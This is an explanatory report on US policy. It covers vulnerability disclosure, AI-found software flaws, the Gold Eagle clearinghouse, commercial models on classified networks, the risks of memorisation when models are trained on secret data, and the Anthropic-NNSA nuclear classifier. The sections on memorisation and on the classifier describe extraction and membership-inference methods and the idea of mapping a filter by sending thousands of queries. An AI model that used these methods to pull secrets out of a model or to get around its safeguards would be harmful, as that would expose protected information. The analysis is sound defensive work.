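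Officials have claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review, but that rate doesn't measure how dangerous the withheld flaws are. If an agency disclosed 39 minor flaws and kept one as powerful as EternalBlue, its disclosure rate would be 97.5%. The rate also leaves out flaws that never reach the board, such as those an agency buys under a nondisclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government on similar terms. The agency must tell the board's chair about these exclusions, but the public never learns their number.

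Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and used to work at Microsoft, doubts that the board can reliably judge risk. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to learn which medical devices and banking machines contained its code. Most of the process is set by policy rather than law, so a president could reverse the preference for disclosure. The Century Foundation, a think tank, judged in 2017 that the process was not working.

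The National Cryptologic Foundation (2017) reports that Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, answered that the government needs some flaws to pursue very capable adversaries who would otherwise escape detection. Officials also deny hoarding. Daniel wrote in 2014 that a huge stockpile would leave Americans unprotected, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*. Healey, whose research supports him, estimated from interviews and budget documents that the NSA held dozens of zero-days rather than hundreds or thousands (Fortune, 2016). The agency has also disclosed valuable flaws. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* discusses a severe one in Windows that the NSA reported to Microsoft. These replies make a large stockpile unlikely, but even a small one is a risk, since EternalBlue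 was a single tool.

### How often other people find the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest when nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies published in 2017 produced very different estimates of that likelihood.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined rare data from a private research group on 207 zero-day exploits dating from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile each year. An exploit and its flaw lasted 6.9 years on average.

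In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for flaws that two or more people had reported, and estimated that this happens to roughly 15% to 20% of flaws a year.

If the chance that someone rediscovers a flaw in one year is r, the chance that nobody does in n years is (1 − r)^n, so the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − r)^n. Over three years, an annual chance of 5.7% becomes 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%, and an annual chance of 20% becomes 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

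| Yearly rate | Found within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 5.7% | 16% | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 49% | 67% |

An official who expects to use a flaw for three years might accept a one in six risk that outsiders will find it in that time, but not a one in two risk. The risk also grows with the size of the collection. An agency with fifty flaws should expect outsiders to find about three of them a year at the lower rate and ten at the higher rate.

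Both studies have weaknesses. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study had a small sample from one group and could count only discoveries that became public. It would have missed any discovery that a foreign intelligence service kept secret, so the true rate is probably above 5.7%. Herr and colleagues studied popular products whose makers mostly pay for reports of flaws, which draws many people to search the same code with similar tools. Many of the flaws those people report are easier to find than the ones a spy agency would keep. The exploits in the RAND study are more like an agency's collection, so its rate is the better starting point for hard-to-find flaws, as long as officials treat it as a minimum.

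An adversary may also learn of a flaw by watching the agency use it. *Buckeye* (Symantec, 2019) found that a hacking group which other researchers link to China had used versions of NSA tools by March 2016, about a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Microsoft's March 2017 patch fixed one of the flaws the group exploited. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools after recording an NSA attack. Learning of a flaw this way is neither a leak nor an independent rediscovery, and neither of the 2017 estimates accounts for it.

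### When AI models find flaws in bulk

Both estimates come from a time when finding a serious flaw took skilled people weeks or months. AI models such as Mythos Preview, which has found flaws that human reviewers missed for decades, can now do much of the searching. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes this as a shift from skilled labour to a process that both attackers and defenders can automate. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast that the main public catalogue of flaws will gain 70,135 entries in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. Better reporting may account for part of any increase.

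Rediscovery should become more common because people who run the same few models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. Restricting a model's release delays this, but perhaps not for long, given how closely open-weight models follow the leading private ones on AISI's cyber tests. No one has yet published a yearly rediscovery rate that accounts for this use of AI. If the rate rose to 50%, for example, the chance of rediscovery within three years would be 87.5%, and few flaws would be worth keeping secret for long.

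However, agencies might not disclose more flaws. A model that finds flaws with little effort also makes each one easy to replace, so an agency could use each for a few weeks and then switch to another. A board that takes days to review a single flaw would struggle to handle so many. The security company Rapid7 has called for an update to the equities process as part of a wider response to AI.

Disclosure also protects people less when software makers cannot keep up with the reports. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris writes that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid bugs reported by Anthropic, and that the company's public dashboard had shown 27 fixes since May. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are a small share of the total. Attackers can use AI to write an exploit for a newly disclosed flaw within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In 2017, owners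 of Windows computers had two months to install a patch before WannaCry, but a warning today may give them far less time.

### Gold Eagle

The US government responded by ordering the creation of a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June to form it. The Treasury was to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and decide which patches should come first.

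The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late, and the White House (2026) announced that it was already taking in reports. CNN's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials declined to name the companies involved. The clearinghouse coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, and at the launch officials had not said which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Its budget is also unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it.

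In August, CISA explained how Gold Eagle's software takes in reports from people who use AI to find flaws, checks whether the flaws are real and merges duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that qualifies opens a case in VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. Analysts then work with the software's maker on a fix. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA aims to announce the flaw at the same time as the maker and the person who found it.

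Security experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive mostly doubted that Gold Eagle would reduce duplicate scanning, because researchers outside it will carry on as before. They saw more value in telling hospitals and utilities which patches to install first. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract every capable hacker. The government would again hold a collection worth stealing, like the one the Shadow Brokers took, though these flaws would be due to be fixed. Officials said they were building a way to share reports without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

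None of the rules published by early September 2026 explains what happens to a flaw that an agency wants to keep. Section 2(d) and the launch announcement do not address the subject. CISA's guidance, as the law firm Wiley Rein summarises it in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), directs reports towards disclosure and repair, which suggests that agencies are not allowed to simply withhold them. But it includes no promise that the NSA, which helped to set up the clearinghouse, will not use a reported flaw before the patch is ready. None of these documents requires an agency to hand over flaws it already holds.

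Older rules cover part of this gap. The equities process applies to flaws that the government and its contractors discover, so it should cover any that government engineers find while working for Gold Eagle. It is less clear whether the process covers flaws that companies report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 largely limits federal agencies' use of threat information shared by companies to protecting systems and dealing with serious crimes and threats to life. This would make it hard to justify using a company's report for espionage. However, the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it.

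The uncertainty could make companies less willing to report. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to reveal unfixed flaws without clearer legal protection. A company that suspected the NSA of using its reports for attacks would have another reason to go straight to the software's maker.

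Gold Eagle could also help settle the argument over rediscovery. If the NSA compared incoming reports with its own collection, it could count how often outsiders find a flaw that it has kept secret. That would directly measure the rate that the researchers had to estimate in 2017, and the equities board could use the figure even if it stayed classified.

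## Commercial AI models on classified military networks

GCHQ and the NSA developed their own secret techniques and tools, but the US military buys its most capable AI models and must move them onto classified networks. An analyst on such a network may wait months after a model's public release for a secure data centre, two approvals and someone to install the model.

### How a model reaches a classified network

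The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts cloud services into "Impact Levels" according to how sensitive their data are. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines the levels up to Impact Level 6 (IL6). IL5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, and IL6 is for classified information up to Secret. The guide does not define IL7, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes it as the level for top-secret and other highly sensitive information.

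A DISA rule, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), requires a company to run an Impact Level 6 (IL6) service on separate equipment from the machines that serve its ordinary customers, in a building approved for classified work. Military users connect through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret material. Staff also need security clearances. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a cloud operated by cleared US citizens, so an engineer who helped build a model may not be allowed to repair it there. DISA still expects an IL6 service to be an exact or close copy of the company's commercial one.

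Approval takes two steps. DISA first assesses the service and, if it is secure enough to hold data at a given level, grants a provisional authorisation. An official in the organisation that wants to use the service then accepts the remaining risk and signs an authority to operate. The provisional authorisation covers only that service. If an AI company runs its chatbot in Amazon's secret cloud, for example, the chatbot gets credit for the security checks Amazon has passed but still needs its own authorisation.

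Updates are also slower. A company can replace a public model overnight, but classified networks have no internet connection, so cleared staff have to bring in the new weights on checked storage devices or through a tightly controlled link, then install and test them. There are no public figures for how long this takes with an AI model.

The clearest timeline for the whole process comes from an unclassified system, ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would provide this version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the company expected to launch it in early July but did so on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. A former defence official called the preparations for this kind of launch "arduous". Staff must find computing power, set up users with different permissions and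 gather the data the model will need. While DISA builds the system, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Nobody has published how long each task took, so it isn't clear which caused the most delay. A classified version would also need a separate building and cleared staff.

In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to arrange for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. He made this a main criterion for buying models, listed authorities to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

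If AI time horizons double every four months, a 203-day lag means publicly available models have a time horizon 3.2 times as long as the military's. The actual gap may be smaller, because OpenAI and the Pentagon spent those 203 days setting up a new service, and ChatGPT Mil may have launched with a model much newer than February's. Later updates should also be faster because the secure system already exists.

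### Claude Gov and the agreements of May 2026

Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, which it said was already in use at the highest level of US national security. According to Anthropic, the government models refuse less often than the public Claude when handling classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to security agencies, and interpret cybersecurity data better.

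The change in refusals is the easiest to understand, because an analyst may need a summary of a stolen document marked secret, which a public model might treat as a request for help with a leak. The other three are claims of better performance, but the announcement includes no test scores to support them. Anthropic also did not say which public model it started from or when agencies first used the modified version.

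On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven more companies to put their AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. They were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and Oracle joined later that day. Anthropic was not included because of a contract dispute with the Pentagon. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the move was "long overdue" and would give staff the same capabilities civilians use every day.

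These agreements did not mean that eight new models were running on secret networks. The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop which companies already had authorisation, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) found no date for when the models would be available. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide cloud services that run other companies' models. According to TechSpot, Reflection had not yet released a model.

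The announcement also left out how any company's classified version would differ from its public one. Nvidia's part of the deal centres on its Nemotron models, which are open, so the Pentagon can modify them without the company's help. Outsiders can examine the original models but would not see the Pentagon's changes.

### GenAI.mil and the "military-tuned" models

In the same announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, the Department of War reported that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil in its first five months. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini at IL5, so those people were using an unclassified system. The figure also counts anyone who has ever tried it. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported that in July, when the total had reached 1.7 million, the Pentagon's chief AI officer still described use at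 higher classification levels as a plan.

Grok for Government joined the platform on the same day as ChatGPT Mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) confirmed that both were cleared only for IL5. When officials discussed their experience with these models in September, DefenseScoop called the models "military-tuned", a term that could suggest the companies had retrained them for war.

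The published differences are more modest. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep military data in government systems and not to train its public models on it, and said its safeguards would support "all lawful uses". The Department of War listed chat, files, projects and custom assistants as the main features at launch, with more to follow. Neither announcement mentions extra training on military material. The wording on lawful uses could allow fewer refusals than in the public ChatGPT, but no one has published a comparison.

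For some users, the government version is worse. One US official said that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer achieved as much as four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official could not connect other software to GenAI.mil, use it inside an email inbox or build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves).

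This estimate comes from one anonymous official, and other accounts conflict with part of it. The Pentagon says GenAI.mil users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. An officer in its AI task force described an agent that cut a cyber job from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team builds on several military platforms, so the agent may not have run on GenAI.mil. The anonymous official may have meant a more capable kind of agent than GenAI.mil allows. The official's complaint was mainly about the tools around the model, which a newer model alone would not fix.

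### The shortage of chips

A classified data centre can lack the hardware for a new model even when it has every approval. In May 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies were struggling to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified clouds because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years for suitable buildings, according to the report, which appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

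The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, which Congress still had to grant, and began redirecting $800 million to get computing power sooner. Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait because their cloud providers could not simply convert commercial data centres to classified work. Classified data centres are physically separate and have stricter security rules. A White House spokesman dismissed the report as "selectively sourced, unverified claims" but declined to discuss the shortage.

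Even with new chips, the NSA would have needed a separate agreement before it could use ChatGPT, because OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not include the agency.

One way around the shortage was to choose a model that ran on older chips. Mythos Preview could run on them, although it ran more efficiently on the new ones. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to continue using it despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

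Agencies could also do some of the work on unclassified networks, which use the public internet and commercial data centres. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose classified information. An analyst could paste in a secret by mistake, or ask a question that reveals what the agency is investigating.

A model can also produce sensitive information by combining documents that are harmless individually. At a conference in November, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described an AI with access to maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment reports and deployment plans. If someone asked it which units would have trouble over the next 60 days, it could produce a list of the military's weak points that appears in none of the documents. Lee's case was hypothetical, and Broadcom sells security products, but anyone who decides document by document what may go onto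 an unclassified system does face this problem.

### Estimating the access lag

Public reports rarely name the version of a model on a classified network, so they support only rough limits on the lag.

| Model | Available to the public | First reported on a classified network | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Never in this form; original model unknown | Before the June 2025 announcement | Unknown |
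| Newest ChatGPT of May 2026 | By 23 May 2026 | Not in general use by 23 May; possibly on Maven by 10 September | More than zero; upper limit unknown |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Not by 23 May 2026 | In use at the NSA by 23 May, probably on a classified network | Government ahead of the public |

The ChatGPT estimate depends on a remark by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On 10 September he said that users of Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military choose targets, had seen "newer versions" of ChatGPT and liked them better than Anthropic's models. If these included the version missing in May, it arrived at most 110 days after the *Times* report. The full lag also includes the time the public had already had that version before the report. But 110 days is very little time to build new classified data centres, so Maven may have received a version that ran on older chips,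 or the Pentagon may have had access to newer chips before the spy agencies did.

Michael also said that all of Maven's work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago". If ChatGPT replaced them at that point, a classified targeting system had it before the Pentagon's office workers received ChatGPT Mil. Officials can give an urgent system priority over a platform for three million people, so higher classification doesn't always mean a longer wait.

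The NSA had access to Mythos Preview before the public did. The *Times* did not name the network on which the agency used the model, but the NSA chose it to get around the shortage on classified systems, which suggests that it ran on one of them.

### Whether the government is behind or ahead

The evidence that the government trails the public is strongest for new versions of widely available models and the tools used with them. Hegseth complained of models that were "months or years old", the spy agencies lacked the right chips, and at least one official worked faster at home. But shortages are easier to learn about than successes, because officials who want faster approvals or billions of dollars have good reason to describe how far behind they are, while an agency that gets excellent results from a model may keep them secret.

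The case that agencies have capabilities the public cannot see depends more on their secret data, looser safeguards and power to act on a model's answers than on the model itself. The *Times* reported that AI had been particularly valuable for finding intercepted messages that analysts had overlooked. According to TechSpot, the military also used Claude during the conflict with Iran and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. None of these accounts measures how much the model helped. The public list of military uses is incomplete because Hegseth's strategy has classified annexes with further AI projects.

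Both views are probably right about different capabilities. The military often gets new models late, but it can do things with an older model that the public cannot do with the latest one. Outside researchers can test a public model to get a fair idea of how well a close copy would reason on a classified network, but not to learn what the government version will refuse or how well it works with classified data. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target would get new models to the military sooner, but outsiders would still know little about how the military uses them.

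## Classified information in AI training and in public safeguards

A commercial model on a classified network can read a secret document and answer questions about it without any change to its weights. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing having AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, which would alter the weights. Government nuclear weapons experts have also used secret knowledge to help Anthropic build a safeguard for the public version of Claude.

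### Looking documents up and learning from them

Companies that connect commercial models to secret files mostly use retrieval. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes software that keeps the documents in a library it can search by meaning as well as by exact words. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches the documents she may read and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. Many systems delete the exchange when the session ends. Each document keeps its own access rule, so an analyst who works on Iraq gets nothing from an agent's report on Chinese weapons, and an administrator can withdraw any document by deleting it.

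Training mixes the effects of different documents in the same weights. For each batch of documents, the training software calculates how changing each weight would affect the model's prediction error, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Each weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is the slope of the error with respect to w and η sets the size of the step. The next batch changes the same weights again, and its slopes depend on the values left by earlier batches. After thousands of steps, nobody can separate one report's contribution to the weights to restrict access to it or remove it.

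Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, told German that if every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". He now runs a company that prepares files for retrieval, so he has a commercial interest in that older method, but other experts share his concern. myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο* reports that Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a trained model could reveal an agent's name to military staff without the right clearance.

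An agency could train a separate model for each group of readers, but the number of models would grow very quickly. Ten compartments of secret information produce 1,023 combinations that a person might have permission to read. A retrieval system handles all of them with one model and a list of permissions.

The Pentagon is considering training because retrieval has limits too. A defence official told MIT Technology Review that training should make models more accurate and effective at certain tasks. A retrieval system can pass on only as many pages as the model can read at once, and a written report can't teach a model to recognise an unfamiliar vehicle in a satellite picture. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German the choice was a catch-22, because a model that has learned enough to be useful has also learned too much.

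### Why a trained model would stay secret

Copies and summaries of classified documents keep the original marking, but the 2009 executive order does not mention model weights. The cautious approach would be to mark a model trained on classified documents like a bound file, which takes the marking of its most secret page. If just one of a million training reports were top secret, the model would then be top secret too, and an officer with only a Secret clearance could not use it even for questions that the other reports answer.

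To lower the marking, officials would need to be confident that no prompt could bring out the top-secret material. Even testers who try millions of prompts can't try every possible one.

For the same reason, the company could not put the improved weights into its public product. It also could not train the public model on the classified model's answers, because those answers might contain secrets. Engineers with clearances could use general lessons in their unclassified work, such as which training settings worked best, as long as these revealed nothing classified.

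Meanwhile the public model would keep improving, and the Pentagon would have to repeat the training on each new version. If AI time horizons double every four months, a classified model based on a year-old public one would start from an eighth of the current public horizon. Training would also make it harder to change suppliers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, according to Vincent. With retrieval, the Pentagon can switch to another company's model and keep the library, but it can't transfer what a model's weights have learned to another company's model.

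### What makes a model memorise

The danger depends on how much of individual documents a model retains. Researchers call it "memorisation" when a model's weights give a particular training passage a very high probability, and "extraction" when someone gets the model to write the passage out. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a common test, in which the tester gives the model 50 tokens from a document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

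Repetition is one of the strongest causes of memorisation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that models reproduce duplicated passages much more often than passages that appear only once, and that memorisation also grows with model size and prompt length. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) adds training duration as another factor. A passage that is missing from the model's most likely answer may still appear if someone asks many times.

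Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that verbatim copying poses little risk for text that appeared fewer than four times in a model's original training data. Companies train models on large, varied datasets and repeat the data only a few times, so the models retain little of any single passage. However, *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research that reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from open-weight models.

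This reassurance applies less well to the Pentagon's plan. A collection of intelligence reports would be far smaller than the public internet, and engineers might train a model on it many times. The reports would mention the same people and places repeatedly and contain many unusual words. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found that small models memorised passages with rare words most strongly, even after the researchers removed all duplicates. One model trained mostly on English could reproduce a whole sequence of Japanese text from a single token. Code names and foreign agents' names may be similarly easy to memorise.

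### How much a model can hold

Morris and colleagues also measured how much information a model can store, treating memorisation as a form of compression. If encoding a passage takes 500 bits with a general language model, but only 200 when the trained model is also available, the trained model has memorised 300 bits of the passage.

To separate memorisation from general skill, the researchers trained models on random sequences. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can compress it only by memorising it. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which made 11 bits per token and 704 bits in total. They gave each model larger and larger collections until the total it had memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (model weight).

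A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the capacity experiment had 20 million parameters, 400 times fewer. Other estimates are lower. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used a similar test with random labels, found about 0.8. An 8-billion-parameter model would then hold about 2 or 0.8 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues and the 2026 paper both measured how much their models stored, so the true limits could be higher.

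Capacity limits how much a model can memorise, but it doesn't protect any particular secret. An agent's name takes perhaps 100 bits, and even the lowest estimate of capacity leaves room for tens of millions of names. The size of the training set matters more. A public model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for about one bit per 520 tokens, so it can't retain nearly all the details. If the Pentagon trained the same model on a million reports of 1,000 tokens each, it would have about 29 bits of capacity per token, or 6 at the lowest estimate. Ordinary English needs only a few bits per token, so the model could in principle store every report word for word. In practice, what the model had learned from public text would already take up some of this capacity.

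A model may also never reveal information it has stored, and it can produce a passage it never memorised. When Morris and colleagues made their training collection large enough, their models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. All the remaining successes came from general skill. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) found that for short names, up to 90% of apparent cases of memorisation were not genuine. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing passages from the training data with similar passages from outside it. An agency would need such a comparison to tell a leak from a correct guess, though a correct guess about an agent's identity could do just as much harm.

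A model can also reveal which documents were in its training data without reproducing them. Morris and colleagues tested this by checking whether a model predicted a given passage unusually well. In some cases they scored 0.97 at identifying training passages, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even though the models reproduced none of them. A foreign spy with access to a trained model and a copy of one of his own government's documents could use this method to find out whether the Americans had that document.

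Engineers can reduce verbatim copying with a technique called Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so that the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. *Apertus* (2025) reports that open models trained this way showed no verbatim memorisation of passages from old books, even when the passages were planted in the training data up to 128 times and the prompts were 5,000 tokens long. This is strong evidence that the technique prevents exact copying. But a model can still retain a name or a location without the sentences around it, and a spy could use those details without a report's exact wording.

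### The proposed protections and progress since March

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the protections the official described. Training would take place in data centres the government has accredited for secret work, on a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using any classified data, the Pentagon would train models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how much they improved.

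That trial is a sensible precaution, because the Pentagon could avoid the risk if training on satellite images brought little improvement. The other measures protect the data from the company and from outsiders, but they do not address Mehta's concern about military users with different permissions. The published accounts do not explain who would be allowed to query the finished model.

Public reports up to November 2026 do not establish whether the plan has advanced. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, September 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract documents, many heavily redacted, including a contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* notes that OpenAI's updated agreement, large parts of which are blacked out, still refers to mission-focused models. The phrase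 could mean models trained on secret data, or ordinary models with different instructions or fewer refusals.

### A public filter built with nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, knows which questions, if answered, would help someone build a bomb. Much of that knowledge is classified. Anthropic could write a filter for its public model but lacked the expertise to decide what the filter should catch.

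In April 2024, NNSA staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been used in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of tests, NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's announcement on 21 August 2025.

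The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company's team. Such a list can identify a worrying question without revealing the answer or why the question matters. The secret knowledge affects what Claude's users can do, although neither they nor most of Anthropic's staff see it.

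Secret knowledge also shaped the Data Encryption Standard, but outsiders could study that cipher's tables, whereas Claude's users can't inspect the classifier. They could still learn something about officials' concerns by sending thousands of questions and noting which ones Claude blocked, so silently flagging conversations for review is safer.

Secrecy also complicated testing the classifier, because the NNSA could not share its classified material and Anthropic did not want to give the government its customers' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate new ones, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts their number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, NNSA staff checked whether the results matched the intended labels, and Anthropic used their comments to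 refine the classifier before repeating the process.

The classifier detected 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. All the errors were missed dangerous prompts, which made up 5.2% of the dangerous prompts and 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts on average would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80.

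Even with a much lower false-alarm rate, most flags can be wrong in ordinary use, because few people ask about building nuclear weapons. If 100 conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, it would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

Anthropic saw false alarms after it began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test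 because the testers had not written their prompts for the classifier. However, a determined weapons builder might disguise questions more carefully than they did. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but published no detection or false-alarm rates for real conversations.

The company offered to share its method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Other companies could run a similar classifier on their own servers. Open-weight models are harder to protect this way, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the classifier.

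### Restricted Data and the Progressive case

The United States has a separate law for nuclear weapons secrets, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. The category excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from it.

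Unlike the 2009 order, the Act does not require an official to classify the information or the government to own or control it. Restricted Data also does not lose its protection automatically after a set number of years. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Read literally, the Act covers an idea about weapons that a private citizen works out at home from library books.

The government tested this reading in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article on how the hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin political magazine. He said he had put it together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent the government a draft to check, and the government asked a federal court to stop publication. It argued that public facts could become dangerous, and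 therefore secret, when combined.

Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March 1979. He thought the article probably was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he found that it contained important concepts missing from the public record, so his ruling did not depend only on the argument about combining public facts. He also weighed the risk that wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war against the temporary loss of press freedom from a wrongful ban.

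The ban lasted less than six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in its November issue. By suing, the government had also confirmed that Morland was right about something important. The appeal court never decided whether the government can ban a text that a private person has assembled from public sources, so the question remains open.

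### When a model does the combining

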